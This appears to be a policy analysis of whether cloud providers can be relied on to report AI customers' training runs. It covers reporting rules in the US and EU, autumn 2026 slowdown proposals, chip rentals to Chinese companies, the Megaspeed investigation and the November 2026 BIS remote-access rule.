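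These investments give the cloud providers little control over what Anthropic trains. Google has an option on non-voting shares, which are mostly held by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the providers still gain or lose money as Anthropic's value changes. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its latest private funding round, so a 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion. If the government blocked a training run and Anthropic's value fell by 5%, a shareholder of that size would lose almost $6 billion, compared with about $200 million in rent for a run that just reaches the old US threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

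Microsoft, Google and Amazon also train their own models, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's filing lists all three as both competitors and cloud suppliers. A provider that owns shares in an AI company wants that company's training run to go ahead, but it might not mind a delay if the two also compete.

### Why a provider might protect its partner

In 2024, Heim and colleagues worried that financial ties between cloud providers and their AI customers could lead to collusion. Those ties have since grown much larger. Nobody has caught a provider filing a false report for a partner, but this isn't evidence that providers would report honestly, because none has been required to file a report.

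A provider that wanted to help its partner would seldom need to lie. Suppose a customer uses 80 million H100-hours on one run. The provider must report the run if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed (about 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP in total), but not if they achieved 34% (about 0.97 × 10^26). Both percentages are plausible, and the provider makes the estimate. It could also count two stages of training as separate runs, or accept the customer's word that half the chips were answering questions from the public.

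These tricks work best near the threshold. A run that occupied most of Oracle's Abilene campus for two months would be far above the threshold on any honest estimate. To hide it, the provider would have to file a false report or none at all, and its billing records would later reveal the run.

Cloud companies already report some customers to the authorities. Heim and colleagues give the example of laws that require providers to report child sexual abuse material. This is weak evidence of how providers would treat a partner, because such customers bring in hardly any money and exposing them helps a provider's reputation. Microsoft does not put 11% of its revenue at risk by reporting them.

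### Why a report might cost almost nothing

Much of what a provider would report about a famous customer is already public. In a November 2026 statement, Oracle said that OpenAI had trained a model called Astra-6 at its data center in Abilene. Oracle was advertising the data center to investors and evidently saw no harm in naming OpenAI. A training-run report would be more sensitive because the government would want it before or during the run, and a competitor would pay well to know when OpenAI's next run starts and how many chips it uses. But OpenAI would lose little if the government kept the report confidential.

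The customer would also struggle to punish the provider for reporting it. If a rule covered every American cloud, the customer would have few other places to go, and long contracts make leaving harder. Anthropic depends on the clouds for sales as well as chips. Their online marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to EconoTimes. It would be unlikely to give up those sales because a provider filed a report.

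Reporting costs the provider more if the government can use the report to delay or stop a run. Suppose a regulator blocks a 90-day run that would bring in about $200 million in rent. A customer who rents by the hour could stop paying, and the provider would have to find another customer for the chips. But a customer with a long-term commitment generally owes the money anyway, and could use the chips to serve its own users in the meantime.

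According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, OpenAI disclosed that it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. Microsoft still earned its $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended that month. This fits the view that a provider with a firm contract can survive an interruption in training, but the evidence is weak. The pause may have been too short to affect the revenue, and the revenue may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales.

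But if a long stoppage kept OpenAI from releasing new models, its revenue would suffer, and Oracle would have to worry about whether OpenAI could pay it $60 billion a year. Microsoft and Amazon would lose money through their shares too. A bare notice to the government costs these companies very little, but a report that might lead to a long stoppage could cost them billions, so they would have much more reason to slant the report.

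### Who has had to report

Lawmakers have mostly put the duty to report on developers. Cloud providers appear in some of the earlier rules, none of which survives.

| Rule | What developers report | What cloud providers must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP, with security measures and test results | Report their own large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
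| BIS proposal (September 2024) | The same runs, every quarter | Report their own large clusters, every quarter | Never finalized |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety compliance and incidents, for models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million | Identify large customers and keep records | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks and serious incidents, for models above 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
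| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | Nothing | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Any model above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | Nothing | Duties on these models began in August 2025 |

Besides the reports on training runs, the 2023 executive order required anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

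The order therefore gave the government a list of training runs from developers and a list of clusters from their owners, with little to connect the two. Oracle would have reported that Abilene existed but not that OpenAI was training on it. The BIS proposal of September 2024 kept this division, but would have made both reports quarterly and extended them to activities planned for the next six months. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. The proposal lapsed in practice when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

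SB 1047 came closer to connecting them. The bill covered operators of clusters above the same 10^20 threshold, and it applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work completely. The bill required KYC screening and record keeping, but it did not require operators to report training runs automatically.

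The penalties for cluster operators were small enough that a provider could have afforded to ignore the clause. The bill capped them at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations, while a single threshold run might bring in $80 million in profit.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several technology trade groups criticized SB 1047, but the public fight was mainly about developers' liability, openly released models, and whether a state should regulate AI at all. The cluster clause played a minor part because it affected very few customers, all of them well known, and developers had bigger complaints. This does not show that cloud providers accepted the clause, since their trade groups had attacked identity checks on foreign customers only months before. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message objected to the bill's approach to developers, criticizing it for singling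 out the largest and most expensive models.

SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, dropped the cluster clause. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They do not have to announce a training run before it begins. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. That much computing costs only about $20 million at current H100 prices. The Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model, which readers can mistake for a cloud provider.

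No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to require a cloud provider to report a domestic customer's training run. A cloud company that trains its own model may have to file as a developer, as Google does, but that duty doesn't cover its customers' training runs.

### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, with employee-like access, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including government testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI.

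Parekh describes duties for developers, government agencies and evaluators in this plan, but none for cloud providers. The government would be able to block a training run, a power Parekh compares to a license to train. A provider that reported its partner's training run could therefore cause the run to be blocked. By contrast, Microsoft's own 2023 licensing plan gave data center operators a central role.

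One reason may be Amodei's choice of trigger. In September he considered limiting the computing power used for research on more capable models, but by November he preferred to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. A cloud provider can count chip-hours, but measuring a model's capabilities requires access to the model, which the evaluators have and the provider does not. A provider might still help with the speed limit. A rule that makes a developer wait after finishing a model depends on knowing when training ended, which power and network records could confirm.

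Another slowdown plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have developers log every job they run, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish what share of their computing goes into making models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean worry that a developer could follow the rules on some chips and hide or misreport the rest. An earlier set of proposals from the same organization, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also relies on auditors inside the companies. An obvious way to find missing chips would be to check the cloud provider's invoices, which the developer does not write.

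OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. According to Parekh, it calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes but specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. States may move first. Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a law, California could revive something like the cluster clause.

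### What a second report would catch

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should report too, because governments otherwise rely on what AI companies say about themselves, and those companies have growing reasons to obscure what they are doing. If a developer failed to mention a run, its provider's billing records would show tens of millions of unexplained chip-hours. They would also show if a developer had greatly understated a run's size. But they wouldn't help detect false claims about safety tests or the model's capabilities, which may matter more.

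Even a report of a customer's size would need precise figures. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 provide about 3.7 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so OpenAI could hide one by leaving just 2% of its computing out of its accounts. An invoice is accurate enough to reveal that gap, but a rough estimate from power use probably isn't.

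The government would also need invoices from every company that supplies computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while a headline from Rijo's publication puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion. If the two totals count the same kinds of contract, the three largest clouds hold only about a third. Some of the rest may not count as cloud computing. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and also acts as a lender, because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes. A rule written for companies that rent out computing over the internet might not cover a lease like that.

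The value of a second report depends mainly on whether the provider decides independently what to report. Suppose a developer fails to report one run in 20. If the provider independently misses one run in ten, both reports are missing for only one run in 200. Now suppose the provider follows the developer's lead in 80% of the cases where the developer doesn't report, and still misses one in ten of the rest. Both reports are then missing for about one run in 24, so the second report adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why a report from Microsoft on OpenAI deserves less trust than one from a provider with no shares in its customer. A report from Oracle would also be doubtful, because Oracle depends so heavily on OpenAI's payments.

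The problem is worse with Google, which trains mostly on its own chips, so there is no outside provider to ask. Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover companies like this, so that a developer could not avoid it by calling its computing internal. But a second report from another department of the same company would not be independent. A regulator would have to rely on inspectors, or on outside records such as Google's chip purchases and electricity use.

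A developer might sometimes want its cloud provider to disclose its compute use. Larsen and Dean note that verified figures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down. A developer that had given up a lead over its rivals would want proof that it had done so, and its provider could easily provide this in a signed statement of chip-hours. Financial auditors similarly ask a client's bank to confirm a balance. The developer's consent would also resolve the provider's problem under the Stored Communications Act. This method works only for developers that want outsiders to check them, since a developer hiding a training run would not consent.

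## How did providers treat Chinese customers before remote access was restricted?

Cloud providers' dealings with Chinese AI companies show what providers do when the law leaves the choice to them. Starting in 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but cloud providers could legally rent the same chips to those companies until November 2026. A provider that shared the government's concerns could have turned these customers away, but it would have lost the revenue.

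### Why renting was legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote to a company that had asked whether export rules applied to cloud computing. It said that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technical knowledge. The provider did not have to ask the customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if a foreign customer sent its results home.

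BIS made an exception for weapons, requiring a license if a provider knew that its service would directly help a missile program in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere. Commerce later used the same knowledge standard in its 2024 proposal.

BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back, but the program stays on the server. Export controls therefore did not stop a data center from serving customers in countries where it could not have shipped the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

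The rules for buying chips were much stricter than the rules for renting them. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license to receive advanced chips, even at a site in another country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore could not freely buy chips for a data center of its own in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance. This difference created a business for operators across Asia, who rented their chips to Chinese companies for training models.

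### Partial duties before November 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. It included a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign they should investigate. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, the flag applied when a provider helped train a closed model using more than 10^26 FLOP for a customer based outside the United States and 18 allied countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model, and to apply for a license if needed. A provider that failed to do so risked aiding a violation.

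The red flag combined screening with attention to training runs, which few other rules have done. But it relied on the customer's answer, and the provider had nothing to report to the government unless the model needed a license. The red flag also had little time to change anyone's behavior. Companies had until mid-May 2025 to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, and that month BIS announced it would not enforce the new requirements. In separate guidance, BIS warned that a company might still need a license if it knew that chips would train a Chinese customer's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this warning did not cover commercial chatbots.

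BIS set more detailed screening requirements in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to buyers in China case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions. The buyer had to run rigorous KYC checks to keep prohibited users, such as military ones, from accessing the chips remotely. The license application had to list any remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose parent company was. A buyer that rented out the chips needed BIS's permission to transfer models trained on them to anyone not listed in the application.

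These conditions applied only to chips sold into China under the new policy. A Chinese cloud company renting out H200s in Shanghai would have had to screen its users, while a Malaysian company could rent newer chips to ByteDance without screening. Chinese customs officers then blocked the chips, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so the conditions may have had little effect.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In response to questions from companies, BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. But it told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The guidance covered who could receive chips but did not address renting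 out access to them.

By August, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS could already have restricted some rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. It had fewer tools for data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to an American cloud company is not an export. Congress considered a bill to cover rentals from data centers at home and abroad.

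The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), but the Senate did not take it up. A new version passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that the debate lasted about 14 minutes and that all 22 opponents were Republicans. The bill would let Commerce extend export controls to remote access where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. It would not itself ban any rentals.

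The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it met resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. It was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it before then.

Providers therefore had two years' warning that Congress might restrict these rentals. Tan nonetheless expects Chinese customers to use much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts lasting five to seven years. Providers either doubted that the Senate would act or thought the money justified the risk.

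### Who rented to Chinese companies

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rented. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thought the true number was probably near the low end. The lower figure is about 40% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and would cost roughly $12 billion to $16 billion a year at April 2026 prices for one-year contracts. As far as King knew, no provider shared its own figures with the public or the US government.

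Journalists and analysts have described several large deals:

| When | Customer | Provider | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ByteDance | Oracle, in the United States | H100 chips, number unknown |
| June 2025 | ByteDance | Oracle, in Southeast Asia | One site expected to reach 600 to 700 megawatts |
| November 2025 | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | An Indonesian telecom company | About 2,300 Blackwell chips, in servers worth some $100 million |
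| December 2025 | Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese company | 15,000 Blackwell chips for $1.2 billion |
| March 2026 | ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwell chips planned, costing over $2.5 billion |

The Information revealed Oracle's business with ByteDance in 2024, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement. A year later, that business had grown far beyond the United States. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) believed that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and that most of Oracle's AI capacity in Southeast Asia served it. They credited the partnership with turning Johor, in southern Malaysia, into part of the world's second-largest AI data center hub. These are outside estimates because Oracle does not publish a breakdown by customer.

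Google was apparently involved as well as Oracle. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, Dylan Patel, one of the three, called ByteDance a top Google customer.

The smaller operators took on more risk for their size. Aolani Cloud was running about $100 million of hardware when news came out of its plan to deploy chips for ByteDance, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. If the plan went ahead, those chips would make up about 96% of Aolani's hardware, even if all its existing machines served other customers. Aolani could then hardly afford to lose ByteDance. Unnamed people described the plan to the Wall Street Journal, whose account Reuters summarized in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* identifies Datasection by name, and Tan gives the size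 of its contract with Tencent.

The deals also differ greatly in how soon they could produce a training run large enough to report. At 40% of peak speed, the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance could reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would take about a year and a half. Tan describes INF Tech's chips as enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

Each of these providers seems to have known who its customer was, so it would have learned nothing new from a basic KYC check. Knowing the customer's identity mattered more in other cases. According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Chinese tender documents that surfaced in 2024 also showed universities and research institutes using Amazon's and Microsoft's services through Chinese intermediaries. The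 known purchases were small. To identify such a customer, Amazon or Microsoft might have had to ask the intermediary whom it was buying for, and no rule required them to ask.

All these arrangements appear to have been lawful, unlike the smuggling of chips into China. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Legal rentals may therefore have given Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggled chips did.

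### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-known case of a provider suspected of breaking the law. It split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. It then quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Megaspeed could legally rent those chips to Chinese customers. US investigators wanted to know whether it had also sent some of the chips to China.

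Tom's Hardware reported that officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centers. That could mean that chips had gone to China, or that they were in storage or at undisclosed sites. Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia says it inspected the company's data centers and found no evidence of diversion.

According to a joint statement by the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

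Accounts of what happened next differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that Commerce's investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement, which appeared a week later, said it was correcting inaccurate reporting and presented the handover to the Justice Department as the natural next step. As of November 11, 2026, nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

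Later that month, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that they had done so.

Megaspeed's landlords then began to drop it as a tenant. DayOne, which owns data centers in Malaysia, told lenders that it was ending its contracts with a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The investigation had been public since October 2025, when The New York Times published *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. DayOne may have been asking questions privately for months, but it is not known to have acted until after the blacklisting. ByteDance was by far DayOne's largest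 customer. The Megaspeed subsidiary rented 18 megawatts, probably less than 2% of DayOne's capacity under contract, so losing it would have done DayOne little harm.

### The case for serving Chinese customers

The simplest defense of these providers is that they obeyed the law. BIS had twice stated its position in writing and, at least after 2024, could read about Oracle's rentals in the press. A provider could reasonably conclude that the government had chosen to allow such rentals. Critics in Congress also see the law as the problem. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, argued that export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link".

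Providers can also argue that refusing Chinese customers would have achieved nothing because those customers would have gone elsewhere. In 2024, American trade groups warned that strict rules would drive customers to foreign clouds, including Chinese ones. Tan thinks data centers in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips if American rules became too burdensome.

During these years, however, Chinese clouds were a poor substitute for customers who needed the best chips. China faced a severe shortage of domestic AI chips for export, and its leading AI companies were paying large sums to rent Nvidia's abroad. In November 2026, some Chinese companies that feared new restrictions hurried to reserve overseas capacity, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny relayed. They would have had little reason to hurry if Chinese clouds had offered equivalent capacity.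 If Oracle had turned ByteDance away, ByteDance would more likely have gone to another company with Nvidia chips than to a Chinese cloud. A single provider could do little to prevent that, but a rule covering all owners of American chips might have.

The most ambitious defense of renting to Chinese companies is that it gave the United States leverage, because a renter can lose access overnight. Heim and Egan made a similar argument in 2023. Tan adds that the government can use the threat of a cutoff only once, so it may be wise to save it until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Using it early could also push China to make its own chips sooner or to retaliate, such as by restricting rare earth exports. In the meantime, US intelligence agencies might learn something about Chinese AI from American cloud providers, because the law can compel these companies to hand over information on foreigners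 abroad.

Critics reply that unlimited renting weakened Washington's existing leverage. The United States had used export licenses to bargain with Beijing, and China had less reason to make concessions for chips its companies could use remotely. Cutting off a customer also does not recover the models it has already trained. Cloud providers told The Information in 2024 that it would be hard to stop ByteDance from sending finished models to China, according to Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the resulting models home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the case.

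The leverage argument is strongest for a customer of an American cloud inside the United States, where Washington can most easily collect intelligence and enforce an order. It is much weaker for Aolani Cloud or INF Tech's supplier in Indonesia. Tan suspects that Chinese companies preferred third countries partly because US agencies could see less there. To time a cutoff well, the government would also need to know who was training what. In the summer of 2026, BIS was still trying to find out how the rentals worked.

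The government would decide when to use its leverage and cut off ByteDance, but Oracle would lose the revenue and could be left with a half-empty data center. A provider has more reason to lobby against a cutoff when the contract is longer and the customer is larger. Leverage that grows as providers rent out more chips may therefore also become harder to use.

### Did any provider hold back?

The only refusals on public record came from two small American cloud companies, which turned down requests from ByteDance and China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, for servers with H100 chips. According to Engadget, they thought the deals "seemed to go against the spirit of U.S. chip restrictions". Refusing may have cost them little if other customers were waiting for the chips, but they had no legal duty to refuse.

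There may have been other refusals that went unreported, since a company that turns ByteDance away has little reason to announce it, while a signed contract involves servers, buildings and suppliers that reporters can trace. But the amount of business that went ahead suggests that restraint was uncommon. As early as January 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that companies like ByteDance had "unfettered access" to AI chips through various clouds.

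A provider's size does not predict whether it refused Chinese customers. Oracle and, by Patel's account, Google served ByteDance, though both had plenty of other business. No hyperscaler is known to have refused a lawful Chinese AI customer, but little is public about any direct contracts Amazon or Microsoft may have had for large AI clusters. Two small American operators refused, while Aolani, also small, planned to serve a single Chinese client by buying 25 times as much hardware as it already had.

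Dependence on the customer may be a better explanation. By mid-2025, ByteDance was probably too important to Oracle's AI business for Oracle to give it up voluntarily, and Aolani's expansion plans depended on the company. The two companies that refused had not yet built anything for ByteDance or China Telecom. An American company also had more reason than a Malaysian one to care about opinion in Washington. But with so few known cases, chance or the views of a few executives could explain the difference.

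Oracle accepted ByteDance as a customer knowing exactly who it was, which suggests that knowing a customer's identity has little effect, on its own, on whether a provider accepts it. No provider is known to have volunteered a report to the US government on a Chinese customer's training run. But the government allowed Oracle and Google to accept these customers, so this doesn't show that either would ignore a law, and the fear of a penalty might have changed their decisions.

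Much of this business stopped only when the rules changed. Companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business in the first weeks after the November 2026 rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's data.

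## What did the November 2026 remote-access rule change?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to provide advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, which is the broadest know-your-customer duty the United States has placed on cloud providers. The rule does not require anyone to report training runs. Within two weeks, companies that sell Nvidia chips and banks that finance data centers had set their own conditions, some stricter than the law.

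### What needs a license

BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, so the new rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a license to send advanced chips abroad, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

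An operator may need a license even if it had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips. If it later serves Chinese customers above the threshold, that counts as a change in how it uses the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the control then applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

Operators that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that want more American chips, and less to one that already has all the chips it needs for a five-year contract with ByteDance. However, BIS could also put that operator on the Entity List for evading the rule.

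BIS will judge license applications case by case. An applicant would presumably have to name its Chinese customers and state how much computing power they use, information BIS was still trying to gather in the summer of 2026. BIS could also attach reporting conditions to a license, but the rule itself does not require anything like a training-run report.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that decides what a social network shows each user. To use this exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is doing with the chips. This is difficult with ByteDance, which both trains language models and recommends videos to TikTok's users. Researchers have tested monitoring methods that can separate training from other work, but they have not shown that these methods can tell one kind of training from another. A provider that wanted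 to keep ByteDance as a customer could accept its claim that the chips were for recommendations.

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first and will accept them until January 19, 2027. The comment period ends four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so many operators will have to decide what to do before BIS responds.

### How low the threshold is

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the result is the same, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s:

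12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Renting them would cost about $20 million a year at the market rate in late November.

The known Chinese deals of 2025 and 2026 were much larger than the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are six or seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia are about 100 times it.

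TPP measures the speed of the chips a customer can use, not how much computing the customer has done. A provider can calculate it from the contract before the customer starts, without estimating how busy the chips will be. This makes the threshold harder to manipulate than one based on training runs. It also means the rule covers customers who only run finished models, as BIS intended.

It is less clear whose chips count toward the total. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to what a data center supplies to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley describes supply to "an entity". The difference may just be loose wording, but ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together and not separately. If their use counts together, a provider has to know the parent company of every customer at a large site, however small the customer. If Chinese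 companies used 1.5% of a data center with 100,000 H100s, the same as China's share of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, they would be using 1,500 chips, about twice the threshold.

The rule also adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from unrelated operators. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would require about 43 operators, each supplying just under 760 H100s. Spreading the same run over a year would require about 11. Splitting a run this way is therefore a poor way to train a frontier model, but it could work well for a smaller one.

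### Does it still pay not to ask?

The rule relies on a knowledge standard, so a provider can benefit from not asking about its customers. In the earlier example of a prohibited customer worth $20 million in profit, a 20% chance of losing $300 million made the expected penalty $60 million. If not asking cuts the chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $15 million, which is less than the profit.

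The rule directs data centers and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A provider with no record of such checks can no longer defend its ignorance by arguing that it wasn't expected to ask.

If a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its ownership, the rule also presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). An exporter that gets no answer therefore has good reason to refuse the sale.

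As Faisal describes it, however, the presumption concerns who owns the data center, not who rents its chips. A data center with well-documented Malaysian owners could disclose everything and still have ByteDance as its main tenant. The exporter and the operator would both have to ask about tenants as part of their ordinary due diligence, but the word "robust" leaves them some choice about how thoroughly to check. An operator could accept a Singaporean company's registration papers, find no Chinese parent in them, and keep them as evidence of its check without ever asking where the company's money came from.

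A seller has less reason to keep asking how its chips are used after it ships them. Morrison Foerster explains that the seller needs a license only if it has knowledge at the time of the transaction. If it ships chips in January and learns in June that they serve a Chinese company, the January shipment should not become a violation. By then the operator, not the seller, needs a license, although the seller would have to consider what it learned before selling to that operator again.

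Customers may also be able to avoid the rule lawfully by relocating, because it depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. An AI developer that moved both headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore, for example, could fall outside it. BIS would have to decide whether the move was genuine, and a cloud provider that wanted the business would have little reason to question it.

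### Who gets an advantage

The rule appears not to cover chips installed in the United States. Its background section refers to data centers "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas" ones. In export law, an export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of chips to Oracle for a site in Texas is none of these, so Oracle could apparently still rent those chips to ByteDance without a license.

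An American provider might hesitate to do so, since the government has just tried to stop the same business abroad. It would also need spare chips, which were scarce in autumn 2026. But neither of these restraints would come from the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce close the gap, if the Senate passes the bill before it lapses in January.

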